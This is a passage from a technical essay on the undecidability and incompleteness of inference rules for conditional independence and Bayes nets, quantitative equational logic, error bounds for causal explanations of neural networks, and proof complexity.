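Later results ruled this out by showing that no algorithm can always decide whether some independence statements imply another. Li (2021), in *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication*, first proved this for problems in which one variable has to be binary. Li removed this condition in a further paper, and Lukas Kühne and Geva Yashfe independently proved the same theorem.

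Independence statements can encode computations because they can force variables to have a precise structure. Suppose that X, Y and Z are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third, like two fair coin tosses and their exclusive-or. One can express "Y determines X" as the independence statement X ⊥ X | Y, since a variable is independent of itself only if nothing about it remains uncertain. Now take values x, y and z that can occur together. Since any two of them determine the third,

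P(x) P(z) = P(x, z) = P(x, y, z) = P(y, z) = P(y) P(z)

and therefore P(x) = P(y). Repeating this for other values shows that each variable takes all its values with equal probability, and that all three have the same number of values.

With more statements of this kind, Li forces the possible value pairs of two variables to form cycles, and joins the cycles into a grid that wraps around at the edges. Further variables place a square tile with coloured edges on each cell. The statements can all be true only if a given set of tiles can cover such a grid with matching colours along every edge. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because tiles can encode the steps of any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

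These proofs use an unlimited number of independence statements, and it might take an unlimited number of graphs to express them. In practice, someone is more likely to have two graphs, perhaps from two experts. Li proved in 2024 that even for two graphs over the same variables, no algorithm can always determine whether they together imply a given independence statement. It is also undecidable whether two graphs together imply a third. So no data structure can summarise two graphs in a way that lets a program answer every question about independence.

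### Why no rules can be complete

Undecidability alone does not rule out complete rules. First-order logic is undecidable, but its rules are complete, so a program can find every valid formula by listing derivations.

For independence, a program can find the false implications. An implication is false if some distribution satisfies the premises but not the conclusion. If each variable is limited to k values, the distribution consists of finitely many probabilities, and every independence statement is a set of polynomial equations in them. An algorithm due to Alfred Tarski can decide whether some solution to the premises' equations violates the conclusion. A program can therefore try k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Makowski (2024) explains in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* that this search finds a counterexample to every false implication.

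Now suppose there were a sound and complete set of rules whose steps a machine could check. A second program could then list all derivations and would eventually reach every true implication. Running it alongside the search for counterexamples would decide any implication, because the derivation search stops if the implication is true and the counterexample search stops if it is false. Li's theorem shows that this is impossible, so no such rules exist, finite or infinite.

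Any sound set of rules will fail to derive some true implication, even if the rules are the axioms of set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics rests. Li points out that one can construct two graphs and an independence statement for which those axioms, if they are consistent, can't be used to prove or disprove that the graphs imply the statement. The graphs would be enormous. The implication must be true, because a counterexample would be a finite object that could be verified within set theory.

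### Restrictions that restore decidability

If every variable has at most a given number of values, the search for counterexamples is finite, so the problem becomes decidable. The limit must apply to every variable, since the 2021 theorem shows that limiting just one leaves the problem undecidable. Makowski proved that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard even for binary variables, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time. The best known general method may need memory exponential in the length of the question. For example, a distribution over 100 binary variables has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 free probabilities.

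Restricting the form of the statements can also help. According to Li's 2021 survey of known cases, the problem is decidable for statements without a condition, such as X ⊥ Y, and for statements that each mention every variable. The semi-graphoid axioms are complete for the second kind. Reasoning from a single premise is also easier. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (Guo, Yeung and Guo, 2026) gives an exact test for whether one statement that several groups of variables are mutually independent given some condition implies another such statement. The test the paper gives works by putting both statements into a canonical form.

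### Rules for combining Bayes nets

Incomplete rules can still be useful. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), presents a small set of them. Each graph states properties of a given distribution. A proof starts from several graphs that the distribution fits and derives a new graph that it must also fit.

The re-rooting rule reverses arrows in a chain. A distribution that fits X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ also fits X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄, which starts at X₃, and the same is true for any other starting point. The rule preserves probabilities but not the effects of interventions. If a fault at one step of an assembly line causes faults at later steps, one can use the reversed graph to infer earlier faults from later ones, but repairing a later fault doesn't undo an earlier one.

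The Frankenstein rule assembles a new graph from parts of two others. One must be able to list the variables in an order in which no arrow of either graph points backwards. For each variable, one may then take the incoming arrows from whichever graph one likes. In the earlier example, the order X, Y, Z suits both X → Y → Z and X → Z ← Y. Taking Y's arrows from the second graph (there are none) and Z's from the first gives

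```
X      Y → Z
```

which is the conclusion that X is independent of Y and Z together.

The stitching rule joins graphs over different sets of variables. For example, one graph might cover the inside of a control system and another its environment, with the sensors and actuators in both. If the inside and the environment interact only through these shared variables, the rule can join the graphs along them. The graphs must again have a common order, and no shared variable may have parents from both the inside and the environment.

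Bookkeeping rules let one draw conclusions from a single graph. For example, one can always add an arrow that doesn't create a cycle. One rule in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* turned out to be wrong because it allowed reordering any group of variables in which every pair has an arrow between them. Applying it to A and B in W → A → B would give W → A ← B, which falsely implies that W and B are independent. The rule is correct if no arrows enter the group from outside.

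### A proof that carries its error along

Real distributions rarely fit a graph exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they are from fitting. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

which is 0 if the two are equal and positive otherwise. P fits a graph to within ε if its divergence from the graph's product of factors is at most ε.

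The Frankenstein rule has a short proof in this setting. Number the variables X₁ to Xₙ in the common order. For any graph that respects the order, the divergence splits into one term for each variable:

D(P ‖ product for the graph) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The term dᵢ is the average divergence between the distribution of Xᵢ given all earlier variables and its distribution given only its parents. It is never negative, and it depends only on Xᵢ's incoming arrows. Let the terms be aᵢ for one graph and bᵢ for the other. For each i, the combined graph has either aᵢ or bᵢ as its term, so

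error of the combined graph ≤ Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

If the two graphs in the example hold to within 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the conclusion that X is independent of Y and Z holds to within 0.03 bits. Tracking the terms separately often gives a tighter bound, because the combined graph uses only one term for each variable. Stitching adds up three errors, one for each graph and one for the assumption that the two sides interact only through the shared variables. Re-rooting does not change the error.

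Wentworth later proved a general theorem for bookkeeping rules. If every distribution that fits G₁ also fits G₂, then any distribution P that fits G₁ to within ε also fits G₂ to within ε. To prove this, let Q be the product of P's factors for G₁. Q fits G₁ exactly, so it also fits G₂ exactly. Of all distributions that fit G₂, the closest to P is the product of P's own factors for G₂, so that product is at least as close to P as Q is. Together with d-separation, this theorem covers every implication from one graph to another, exact or approximate.

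There is no such guarantee for several premises. Li's 2021 paper cites a theorem by Kaced and Romashchenko about related statements, in which exact independences imply an inequality between amounts of information. For some of these statements, the premises can be arbitrarily close to true while the conclusion remains false by a fixed amount. A rule that combines graphs therefore needs its own error bound.

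### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) apply this approach in *Natural Latents* to ask when two agents must share a concept. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. A mediator is a variable that makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. A redundant variable is one that can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every mediator determines every redundant variable.

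In the exact case, this follows from the definitions. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, with R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, the quantities f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent, but they are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so R has a single value once Λ is known.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. For two parts of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent, because one can measure it in either part and the parts are otherwise independent. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a mediator to explain how the two variables are related. If one agent's mediator is a natural latent, it must be a function of the other's mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. They want to translate between the concepts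 of humans and those of AI systems. Each assumption and the conclusion can be drawn as a graph, so the theorem is another case of several graphs implying a new one.

### Kosoy's question

Reviewing the 2023 rules, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether someone could classify all rules of this kind. In the discussion below Wentworth and Lorell's post, she made the question more precise by asking how hard it is to compute whether a set of Bayes nets implies another Bayes net. She expected that if a set of basic moves generated all such inferences, the problem would probably be in NP, at least if the number of moves were bounded. In that case, every true implication would have a short derivation.

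Li's theorem settles the precise version for variables with finitely many values. The problem is easy with one premise graph but undecidable with two or more. No machine-checkable set of basic moves can therefore generate all the valid inferences, by the argument about listing counterexamples. So Wentworth and Lorell's list is incomplete, as is any sound extension of it.

The theorem concerns all numbers of variables at once. For any fixed number, there are finitely many graphs and finitely many implications between sets of graphs, so a complete list of the true implications exists. But no single program can produce that list for every number of variables. Li's result also doesn't exclude complete rules for special kinds of graphs, or for approximate implications with a prescribed form of error bound.

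Kosoy also asked whether the rules follow from the axioms of some type of category, and some do. A commenter reported deriving a rule that combines separate independences into joint independence by rewriting string diagrams, and Fritz and Klingler note that the semi-graphoid properties follow from the diagrammatic definition of independence. But Li's theorem implies that not all the rules can be derived this way. A program can list every consequence of a recognisable list of first-order axioms, such as the Markov-category axioms. If these consequences included every true implication between graphs, the program would list all of those implications, which is impossible by Li's theorem. Some implications that hold for all finite probability distributions must therefore fail in some other Markov category.

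### Which explanations are affected

The negative results concern claims about arbitrary variables, such as "any system whose variables fit these two graphs also has this independence" or general theorems about which concepts different agents must share. Wentworth and Lorell prove particular claims of this type, but no rule system can derive every true one.

A claim about a particular network is different, because the weights fix how every unit depends on the others. Suppose two teams each publish a partial causal graph of the same network, and someone wants to know whether two features are independent given a third. No program can always answer this from the graphs alone. But with the network and a distribution over finitely many inputs, one can calculate the joint probabilities of the three features and check. The question is then decidable, though the calculation may be far too long to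 carry out.

The consistency equation between a network and its explanation also concerns given mechanisms. Complete rules exist for finite tables and for ReLU networks with piecewise-linear explanations, and Li's theorem does not conflict with them. One can also leave some boxes, such as attention layers, unspecified if the equation must hold whatever they compute, because one can then compare the two diagrams directly. Undecidability becomes a risk when independence assumptions replace the contents of those boxes and the explanation includes everything that follows from them.

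## Explanations that hold only approximately

Trained networks rarely satisfy the consistency equation exactly. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) treats approximation as the normal case and defines an error that is 0 only for a perfect abstraction. Suppose training had given the toy network's hidden unit a bias of −0.97 instead of −1:

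h = ReLU(a + b − 0.97)

If a and b are both 1, h is 1.03 instead of 1, and if only one of them is 1, h is 0.03 instead of 0. The output is still the smaller of h + c and 1, so it differs from (a AND b) OR c by at most 0.03. Most people would accept the explanation, but the exact equation is false, so sound rules can't derive it. A τ that rounds to 0 or 1 would make the equation true here. In a deeper network, someone would first have to show that the errors stay below ½.

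The alternative is to prove a weaker statement, f =ε g, which means that f and g differ by at most ε. This requires specifying a distance and a set of inputs. For the modified network, ε = 0.03 is correct if the distance is the largest difference in output over the eight binary inputs. If we also allow h to be set to −1, ε has to be 1.

### Equations with an error attached

Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2016), in *Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning*, introduced a logic for such statements, and Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Equational Logic*, give a full account of it. These are its main rules:

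| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | s =₀ s |
| Symmetry | From s =ε t, infer t =ε s. |
| Triangle | From s =ε t and t =δ u, infer s =ε+δ u. |
| Weakening | From s =ε t, infer the same statement with a larger error. |
| No stretching | If each input of an operation changes by at most ε, so does its output. |
| Limit | If s =δ t for every δ > ε, infer s =ε t. |

With these rules, one can derive every statement that holds in all models of a given list of axioms. This general completeness theorem leaves the distance open, much as the axioms for free Markov categories leave the contents of the boxes open. For particular distances, Mardare and colleagues add axioms. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Besides the usual laws of random choice, it needs only this axiom:

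if(coin ε, x, z) =ε if(coin ε, y, z)

Two random choices that differ only in an option of probability ε are within ε of each other. To compare a fair coin with a coin of probability 0.3, one first separates out what they have in common:

```
  coin 0.5
= if(coin 0.2, 1, coin 0.375)     0.2 + 0.8 · 0.375 = 0.5
≈ if(coin 0.2, 0, coin 0.375)     by the axiom, with error 0.2
= coin 0.3                        0.8 · 0.375 = 0.3
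```

The true distance is also 0.2. The rules derive a bound on total variation exactly when the bound is true.

*Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, by Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, extends the logic to string diagrams. If f =ε f′ and g =δ g′, then f ; g and f′ ; g′ are within ε + δ of each other. For f ⊗ g, one possible rule adds the errors and another takes the larger of them. Which rule is sound depends on what parallel wires mean. For example, a noisy wire that flips its bit with probability 0.1 is within 0.1 of a plain wire. Two such wires side by side flip at least one bit with probability 0.19, which is more than 0.1, so the rule has to add the errors.

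The paper's completeness theorem for total variation applies to diagrams whose parallel wires stand for alternatives. Only one alternative occurs, so the combined error of two parallel parts is at most the larger of their errors. In a causal diagram, parallel wires stand for variables that all take values together, so the errors add. The theorem still applies if one treats every combination of values as an alternative, but the number of wires then grows exponentially with the number of variables.

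A later theorem, from *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026), covers processes that can choose between several next steps. The distance between two processes is 2⁻ⁿ if they match for exactly n steps. In the paper's main example, the processes match for two steps before one gets stuck, so the distance is at most ¼. One rule halves the distance when both processes first perform the same action.

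| What the expressions describe | Distance or comparison | Complete rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distributions | Total variation, Wasserstein | Mardare and colleagues |
| Finite sets of points | Hausdorff | Mardare and colleagues |
| Probability tables for one variable | Total variation, for the worst input | *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* |
| Matrices of non-negative numbers | Which matrix is larger in every entry | *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* |
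| Processes with choices | Steps until they differ | Różowski and colleagues |

None of these theorems is about neural networks. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* leaves machine learning to future work and leaves open how diagrams should represent distances between the values on a wire.

The limit rule has infinitely many premises, so a proof that uses it is infinite and a machine cannot check it line by line. Różowski and colleagues need the rule to show that a loop performing action a once per round behaves like a loop performing it twice per round. Their other rules can prove that the distance between the loops is at most ½, then at most ¼, and so on, but not that it is 0. According to *Compact Quantitative Theories of Convex Algebras* (Mio, 2025), every complete system for this logic needs some rule with infinitely many premises.

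Some theories still don't need the infinitary rule. Mio proves that every bound implied by the axioms for the Wasserstein distances has a finite proof from those axioms. *Compact Quantitative Equational Theories as Monad Restrictions* (Mio and Riba, 2026) characterises all theories with this property. Roughly, they are the theories for which the finite rules alone, starting from any metric space, build the same free model as the full set of rules.

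### When layers stretch errors

The rule against stretching is a serious limitation for neural networks. A unit with weight 2 turns a difference of 0.01 in its input into a difference of 0.02. Changing how one measures distance across several wires doesn't help, because any calculus with boxes for copying and addition contains a diagram that copies a number and adds the two copies, which doubles differences. Mio uses a more general version of the logic in which operations may stretch distances and an axiom can state by how much, but that version is for formulas, not string diagrams.

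With a known stretch factor, one can bound the error of a whole network. Let f₁, …, fₙ be its layers and g₁, …, gₙ the corresponding parts of the explanation, with τ as the identity. Suppose that fₖ and gₖ differ by at most ε on every value the explanation can produce at that point, and that each fₖ stretches differences by at most a factor L. Write xₖ and zₖ for the values in the network and the explanation after k layers. Then

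```
|xₖ − zₖ| = |fₖ(xₖ₋₁) − gₖ(zₖ₋₁)|
          ≤ |fₖ(xₖ₋₁) − fₖ(zₖ₋₁)| + |fₖ(zₖ₋₁) − gₖ(zₖ₋₁)|
          ≤ L · |xₖ₋₁ − zₖ₋₁| + ε
```

Each layer multiplies the error so far by at most L and adds at most ε. Both start from the same input, so the error is at most ε after one layer, ε(1 + L) after two, and

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

after n. For ε = 0.01 and 12 layers, this gives:

| Stretch factor L | Bound on the final error |
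|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 40.95 |

If the output lies between 0 and 1, a bound of 40.95 rules nothing out. To guarantee a final error of at most 0.1 with L = 2, every layer would have to be accurate to within about 0.000024. Early errors add the most to the bound because they pass through the most layers. With L = 2, the first layer accounts for half of it.

Gauderis and colleagues overlook this when they relax compositional faithfulness to a tolerance ε. They write that reconstructing the individual components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". That is true for ε = 0, but it can fail for ε = 0.01. Suppose every layer of the explanation computes min(1, 2x) and every layer of the network computes min(1, 2x + 0.01), for x between 0 and 1. The two never differ by more than 0.01 on the same input, so every component passes the test. Starting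 from 0, however, the explanation stays at 0, while the network produces 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31, 0.63 and then 1. From the seventh layer on, the explanation outputs "false" and the network outputs "true". Component-level tolerances therefore need stretch factors or a separate test of the whole.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic. In the toy network's output layer, ReLU(h + c) − ReLU(h + c − 1), a change in h affects both ReLUs. Treating them as separate components and adding their errors gives a stretch factor of 2. But the changes partly or wholly cancel, so treating the layer as a single box gives a factor of 1. The same network can therefore have a useful bound or a useless one, depending on how one divides it into components.

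For ReLU networks with piecewise-linear explanations, one can derive a worst-case bound on the whole network as an inclusion in Boisseau and Piedeleu's calculus, without using stretch factors. However, such proofs quickly become impractical.

### Errors between causal models

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, look for a measure of error that behaves well when someone simplifies a model repeatedly. In their example, two air conditioners affect a thermometer. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. With both devices set to their highest level, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the original and the final model. The original predicts a reading above the lowest value 39% of the time, while the final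 model gives such a reading almost no probability. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases where the divergence is arbitrarily small for both steps and arbitrarily large in total. The KL errors in the rules for Bayes nets do add up, but they measure how well one distribution fits several graphs, not the error from a chain of approximations.

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Toss a fair coin to choose one of two distributions, draw a value from it, and ask how many bits the value reveals on average about the toss. The distance is the square root of that number, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, which is less than their sum. They prove that this always happens:

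error of two abstractions in sequence ≤ error of the first + error of the second

For the proof to work, the distance must satisfy the triangle inequality and must not increase when two distributions pass through the same probability table. So if someone simplifies a network to a smaller circuit, and then the circuit to a causal explanation, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors, and neither has to be multiplied by a stretch factor.

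This works because the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores how far apart two values are. If a deterministic network outputs 0.03 and the explanation predicts 0, the distance is 1, the maximum. The modified toy network would fail completely without a τ that rounds. A Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the difference and would give 0.03, but as Rischel and Weichwald point out, errors then add up only if the maps don't stretch distances.

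Their definition also specifies which low-level interventions count, by giving each high-level intervention a probability distribution over low-level ones. "Set total cholesterol", for example, could mean any of several diets, which affect the two types of cholesterol differently. Allowing only diets with similar effects usually makes the error smaller. For the toy network, "set Z to true" could mean setting h to exactly 1 or to a value drawn from those it takes in ordinary runs, and the error may depend on the choice.

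### Worst cases and averages

Rischel and Weichwald take the largest error over all sets of variables one can intervene on and all values one can set them to. Researchers who test explanations on data usually report an average. One of the axioms for the Wasserstein distances shows how the two are related. It has a parameter p ≥ 1:

from x =ε y and x′ =δ y′, infer if(coin q, x, x′) =η if(coin q, y, y′), where η = (qεᵖ + (1 − q)δᵖ)^(1/p)

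Suppose an explanation is off by 0.5 on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest. With p = 1, the combined error is the ordinary average, 0.005. With p = 2 it is 0.05, and as p grows it approaches the worst case, 0.5. Mio's theorem about finite proofs covers the whole range, including the limiting case p = ∞. *Free complete Wasserstein algebras* (Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin, 2018) extends the axioms for finite p to distributions over infinitely many values.

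These distances compare the distributions of outputs, which can match even when every output is wrong. For example, if x is a fair coin toss, x and ¬x have the same distribution but never agree. To compare a network with its explanation input by input, the diagrams must keep a copy of the input as an extra output, and the distance must treat different inputs as far apart.

An average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average is 0.001, at most 1% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, can have an error of 0.1 or more. But the average doesn't identify those inputs, and it may change if the data changes. Suppose a network with 20 binary inputs is completely wrong on only one combination of them. The average error over all combinations is about 0.000001, and 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding the fault, but someone who knows the combination can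 trigger it every time. A worst-case bound rules out such a trigger if the combination is among the inputs the bound covers. However, an irrelevant case can dominate the bound, as h = −1 does in the toy network.

Explanations with low average error can also have high average error when combined. Suppose the explanation of a second layer is wrong only for inputs between 0.69 and 0.71. On test values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it fails 2% of the time. If the first layer always outputs 0.7, the combined explanation fails every time. The composition bound holds for averages if one measures each layer's error on the values the network actually feeds into it, and if L bounds how much the explanation's parts, rather than the network's layers, stretch differences.

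Intervening to set h can give the next layer inputs that are rare or absent in ordinary runs, so the average error on ordinary data is weak evidence about the error on those inputs. Averaging the error over interventions supports conclusions about interventions drawn from the same distribution as those tested, but a claim about every possible setting of h still needs a worst-case bound.

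## How long derivations get and how they are found

The derivations that completeness proofs supply can be enormous, because they pass through a normal form that may be as large as the truth table. A table for 30 binary inputs has 2³⁰ rows, about a billion. A computer that checks a billion rows per second would need about a second for 30 inputs, 13 days for 50, and 40 trillion years for 100. Much shorter derivations often exist, as they did for the relay circuits, but there is a general reason to doubt that they always do.

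### NP, coNP and short derivations

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every yes answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs.

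coNP contains the questions for which every no has a certificate. "Are these two Boolean circuits equal?" is one of them, since a single input on which the circuits differ proves that the answer is no. It is also coNP-complete, which means that every question in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. To translate a question, write the program that checks certificates for "no" as a Boolean circuit whose input is the certificate. The answer to the question is yes exactly when no certificate passes, and then the circuit equals the constant 0.

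Suppose a set of rules for Boolean circuits is complete, a machine can check each step in polynomial time, and every true equation has a derivation of polynomial length.

1. Such a derivation is a certificate that two circuits are equal, so circuit equality is in NP.
2. Every question in coNP translates into circuit equality, so all of coNP is in NP.
3. Exchanging yes and no in this argument puts all of NP in coNP, so NP = coNP.

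Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved this in the 1970s for proof systems in general. They also proved the converse, that if NP = coNP, some system has short, quickly checkable proofs of all true equations. Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, every complete set of rules has families of true equations whose shortest derivations grow faster than any power of the circuits' size. Adding rules can shorten particular derivations, but others will still grow this fast unless the new rules are themselves hard to check.

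Whether NP equals coNP is still open. If P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP, because an algorithm that answers a question also answers its negation. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity described as unsettled on 3 December 2026. Two days later, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page on open problems, also listed the connection between proof length and NP versus coNP as open. In a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle how long derivations must be, since NP and coNP could still be equal.

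For some weak systems, researchers have proved that derivations must be long. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. This is obvious by counting, but its proofs in weak systems of propositional logic are exponentially long, according to *Go Check Yourself*. Nobody has proved such a bound for stronger systems, including one that adds gates for counting modulo a prime. The axioms of Boolean algebra are stronger still, so nobody has ruled out that they give short derivations for everything. The pigeonhole example also suggests that calculi with built-in arithmetic, such as those for ReLU networks, have an advantage over calculi that work on bits.

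### Equality of ReLU networks

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding equality is in P for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

Networks with one hidden layer are easy to compare because each unit bends the function along a single flat boundary, where the unit switches on. We can subtract one network from the other and group the units by boundary. If the bends along every boundary cancel, the difference is a linear function plus a constant, and we can check directly whether it is 0. For example, the slopes of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both rise by 1 at x = 0, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has no bend and equals x.

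This method fails with a second hidden layer. Let f be a network with one hidden layer. Deciding whether f is ever positive is NP-hard. The network ReLU(f) has two hidden layers and is 0 everywhere exactly when f is never positive, so comparing it with the constant 0 is coNP-hard. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use this type of argument to show that their fast test for networks with a bottleneck relies on both of its assumptions. Testing equality becomes coNP-hard if one either removes the bottleneck or keeps it but allows the exceptional weights that their test excludes.

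Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1, as an explanation in terms of true and false does, can make even one hidden layer hard. Take whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ and a target t, write s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and consider the network

ReLU(s − t + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(s − t − 1)

For binary inputs, its output is 1 if s = t and 0 otherwise. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 10, the output is always 0, because no selection adds up to 10. With the target 11, the input (0, 1, 1) gives 1. Deciding whether some selection reaches the target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so three hidden units are enough to make equality hard to decide. The weights have to be very large, since one can quickly tabulate all possible sums of small numbers. The example therefore doesn't show that networks with 8-bit weights are hard to compare.

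Allowing a tolerance doesn't help in the worst case either. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete, so deciding whether they always agree to within ε is coNP-complete.

The argument about Boolean circuits thus applies to any complete rules for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that there is a finite derivation between any two equal networks of the kind they cover, but it can be too long to write down.

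### Diagrams that count solutions

One input is enough to show that two deterministic circuits differ. For quantum diagrams, the corresponding evidence is one matrix entry, and calculating it can mean adding up exponentially many terms. Mitosek (2024), in *Constructing NP^#P-complete problems*, explains the connection with counting. Draw a Boolean formula with n variables as a ZH-diagram and attach the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ to every input. The result is

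N|1⟩ + (2ⁿ − N)|0⟩

where N is the number of inputs that make the formula true. For (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃), which is true for one input out of eight, it is |1⟩ + 7|0⟩. So two small diagrams of this type are equal exactly when their formulas have equally many solutions.

Probabilistic circuits can be used in a similar way to count a formula's satisfying assignments. With a fair coin attached to each of the formula's n inputs, the output is 1 with probability N/2ⁿ, where N is the number of satisfying assignments. Piedeleu and colleagues' rules can reduce the whole circuit to a single coin, but N can then be calculated from that coin's probability.

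The best upper bound Mitosek cites for comparing diagrams is coNP^#P, where #P is the class of problems that count the solutions of NP problems. Complexity theorists believe #P to be much harder than NP. Under this bound, a machine could check in polynomial time that two diagrams differ if it could get the answer to any counting problem in a single step. Mitosek also notes that completeness proofs for universal quantum calculi use exponentially large normal forms, so both the number of rewrites and the size of the intermediate diagrams can be exponential. Clifford diagrams are an exception because, as *ZX-Flow* (2026) notes, the ZX-rules bring them into normal form efficiently, which makes comparing them efficient too.

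De Beaudrap, Kissinger and van de Wetering (2022) prove in *Circuit Extraction for ZX-diagrams can be #P-hard* that extracting a circuit from a diagram is also #P-hard. They encode a Boolean formula in a ZX-diagram that represents a reversible operation, so that one could work out the formula's number of solutions from any small circuit for the operation. A polynomial-time method for extracting circuits would therefore imply P = NP. If a quantum computer could efficiently sample the outputs of any such operation given only its diagram, it could solve NP-complete problems with high probability. PyZX avoids this difficulty by preserving flow conditions that exclude such diagrams. Someone who simplifies a network's diagram to find an explanation could run into a similar obstacle when turning the result back into a causal model.

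### Why many real cases are easier

All of these are worst-case results, which can matter little in practice, as a 2026 discovery shows. Many researchers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implies that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about Boolean formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH with an algorithm that a Claude model discovered, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI also announced a refutation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it saves no time on any input that fits in a computer. Running-time bounds that assume ETH, including some by Stargalla and colleagues, are no longer justified,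 but the coNP-completeness results still hold.

Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing tools often solve practical instances of NP-complete problems. For Boolean formulas, the leading method is conflict-driven clause learning. It tries values for the variables, and when it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible so that it never tries that combination again. If the formula has no solution, these records form a proof that a separate program can check. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat this method.

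Hardware shows why structure helps. Consider two circuits that add 64-bit numbers. They have 128 input bits, so their truth tables have about 3.4 · 10³⁸ rows. Suppose that both work from right to left and pass a carry bit c from each position to the next, but compute the next carry differently:

```
(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a XOR b))
(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b))
```

These formulas agree for all eight combinations of values of a, b and c. A proof can therefore go through the positions in order, show at each one that the two carries are equal, and treat them as a single wire from then on. Checking the carries takes 64 tables of eight rows each, or 512 rows in total. Tools that compare a chip design before and after optimisation rely on internal matches of this kind. They work less well on two multipliers that add their partial results in different orders, because few of the internal values match.

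An optimised quantum circuit also tends to keep much of the original's structure, which probably helps explain why PyZX could confirm all its own results, even though it had no guarantee of doing so beyond Clifford circuits. An explanation of a network that holds for each mechanism separately has the same advantage, because every local equation matches one of the network's internal values with a variable in the explanation. A correct explanation of the whole network that matches few of its internal values may be much harder to prove.

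### Rewriting engines

To apply a rule, a program first has to find the rule's left side inside a larger diagram. Piedeleu and Zanasi stress that a string diagram is both a piece of syntax and a graph. One graph represents every way of sliding the boxes along the wires, so a program that works on the graph never has to search through those moves.

The program also has to reject some apparent matches. Suppose a rule replaces two side-by-side boxes, f and g, with a single box m. If the larger diagram sends the output of f through a third box k into g, the replacement would send an output of m through k and back into m. A circuit without feedback can't contain such a loop, so the program must check that no path leaves the matched part and comes back to it.

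The next problem is choosing among the matches. A program that accepts only steps that shrink the expression can't simplify x ∨ (¬x ∧ y) by this route:

```
  x ∨ (¬x ∧ y)
= (x ∨ ¬x) ∧ (x ∨ y)     by distributivity; the expression grows
= 1 ∧ (x ∨ y)            by x ∨ ¬x = 1
= x ∨ y                  by 1 ∧ a = a
```

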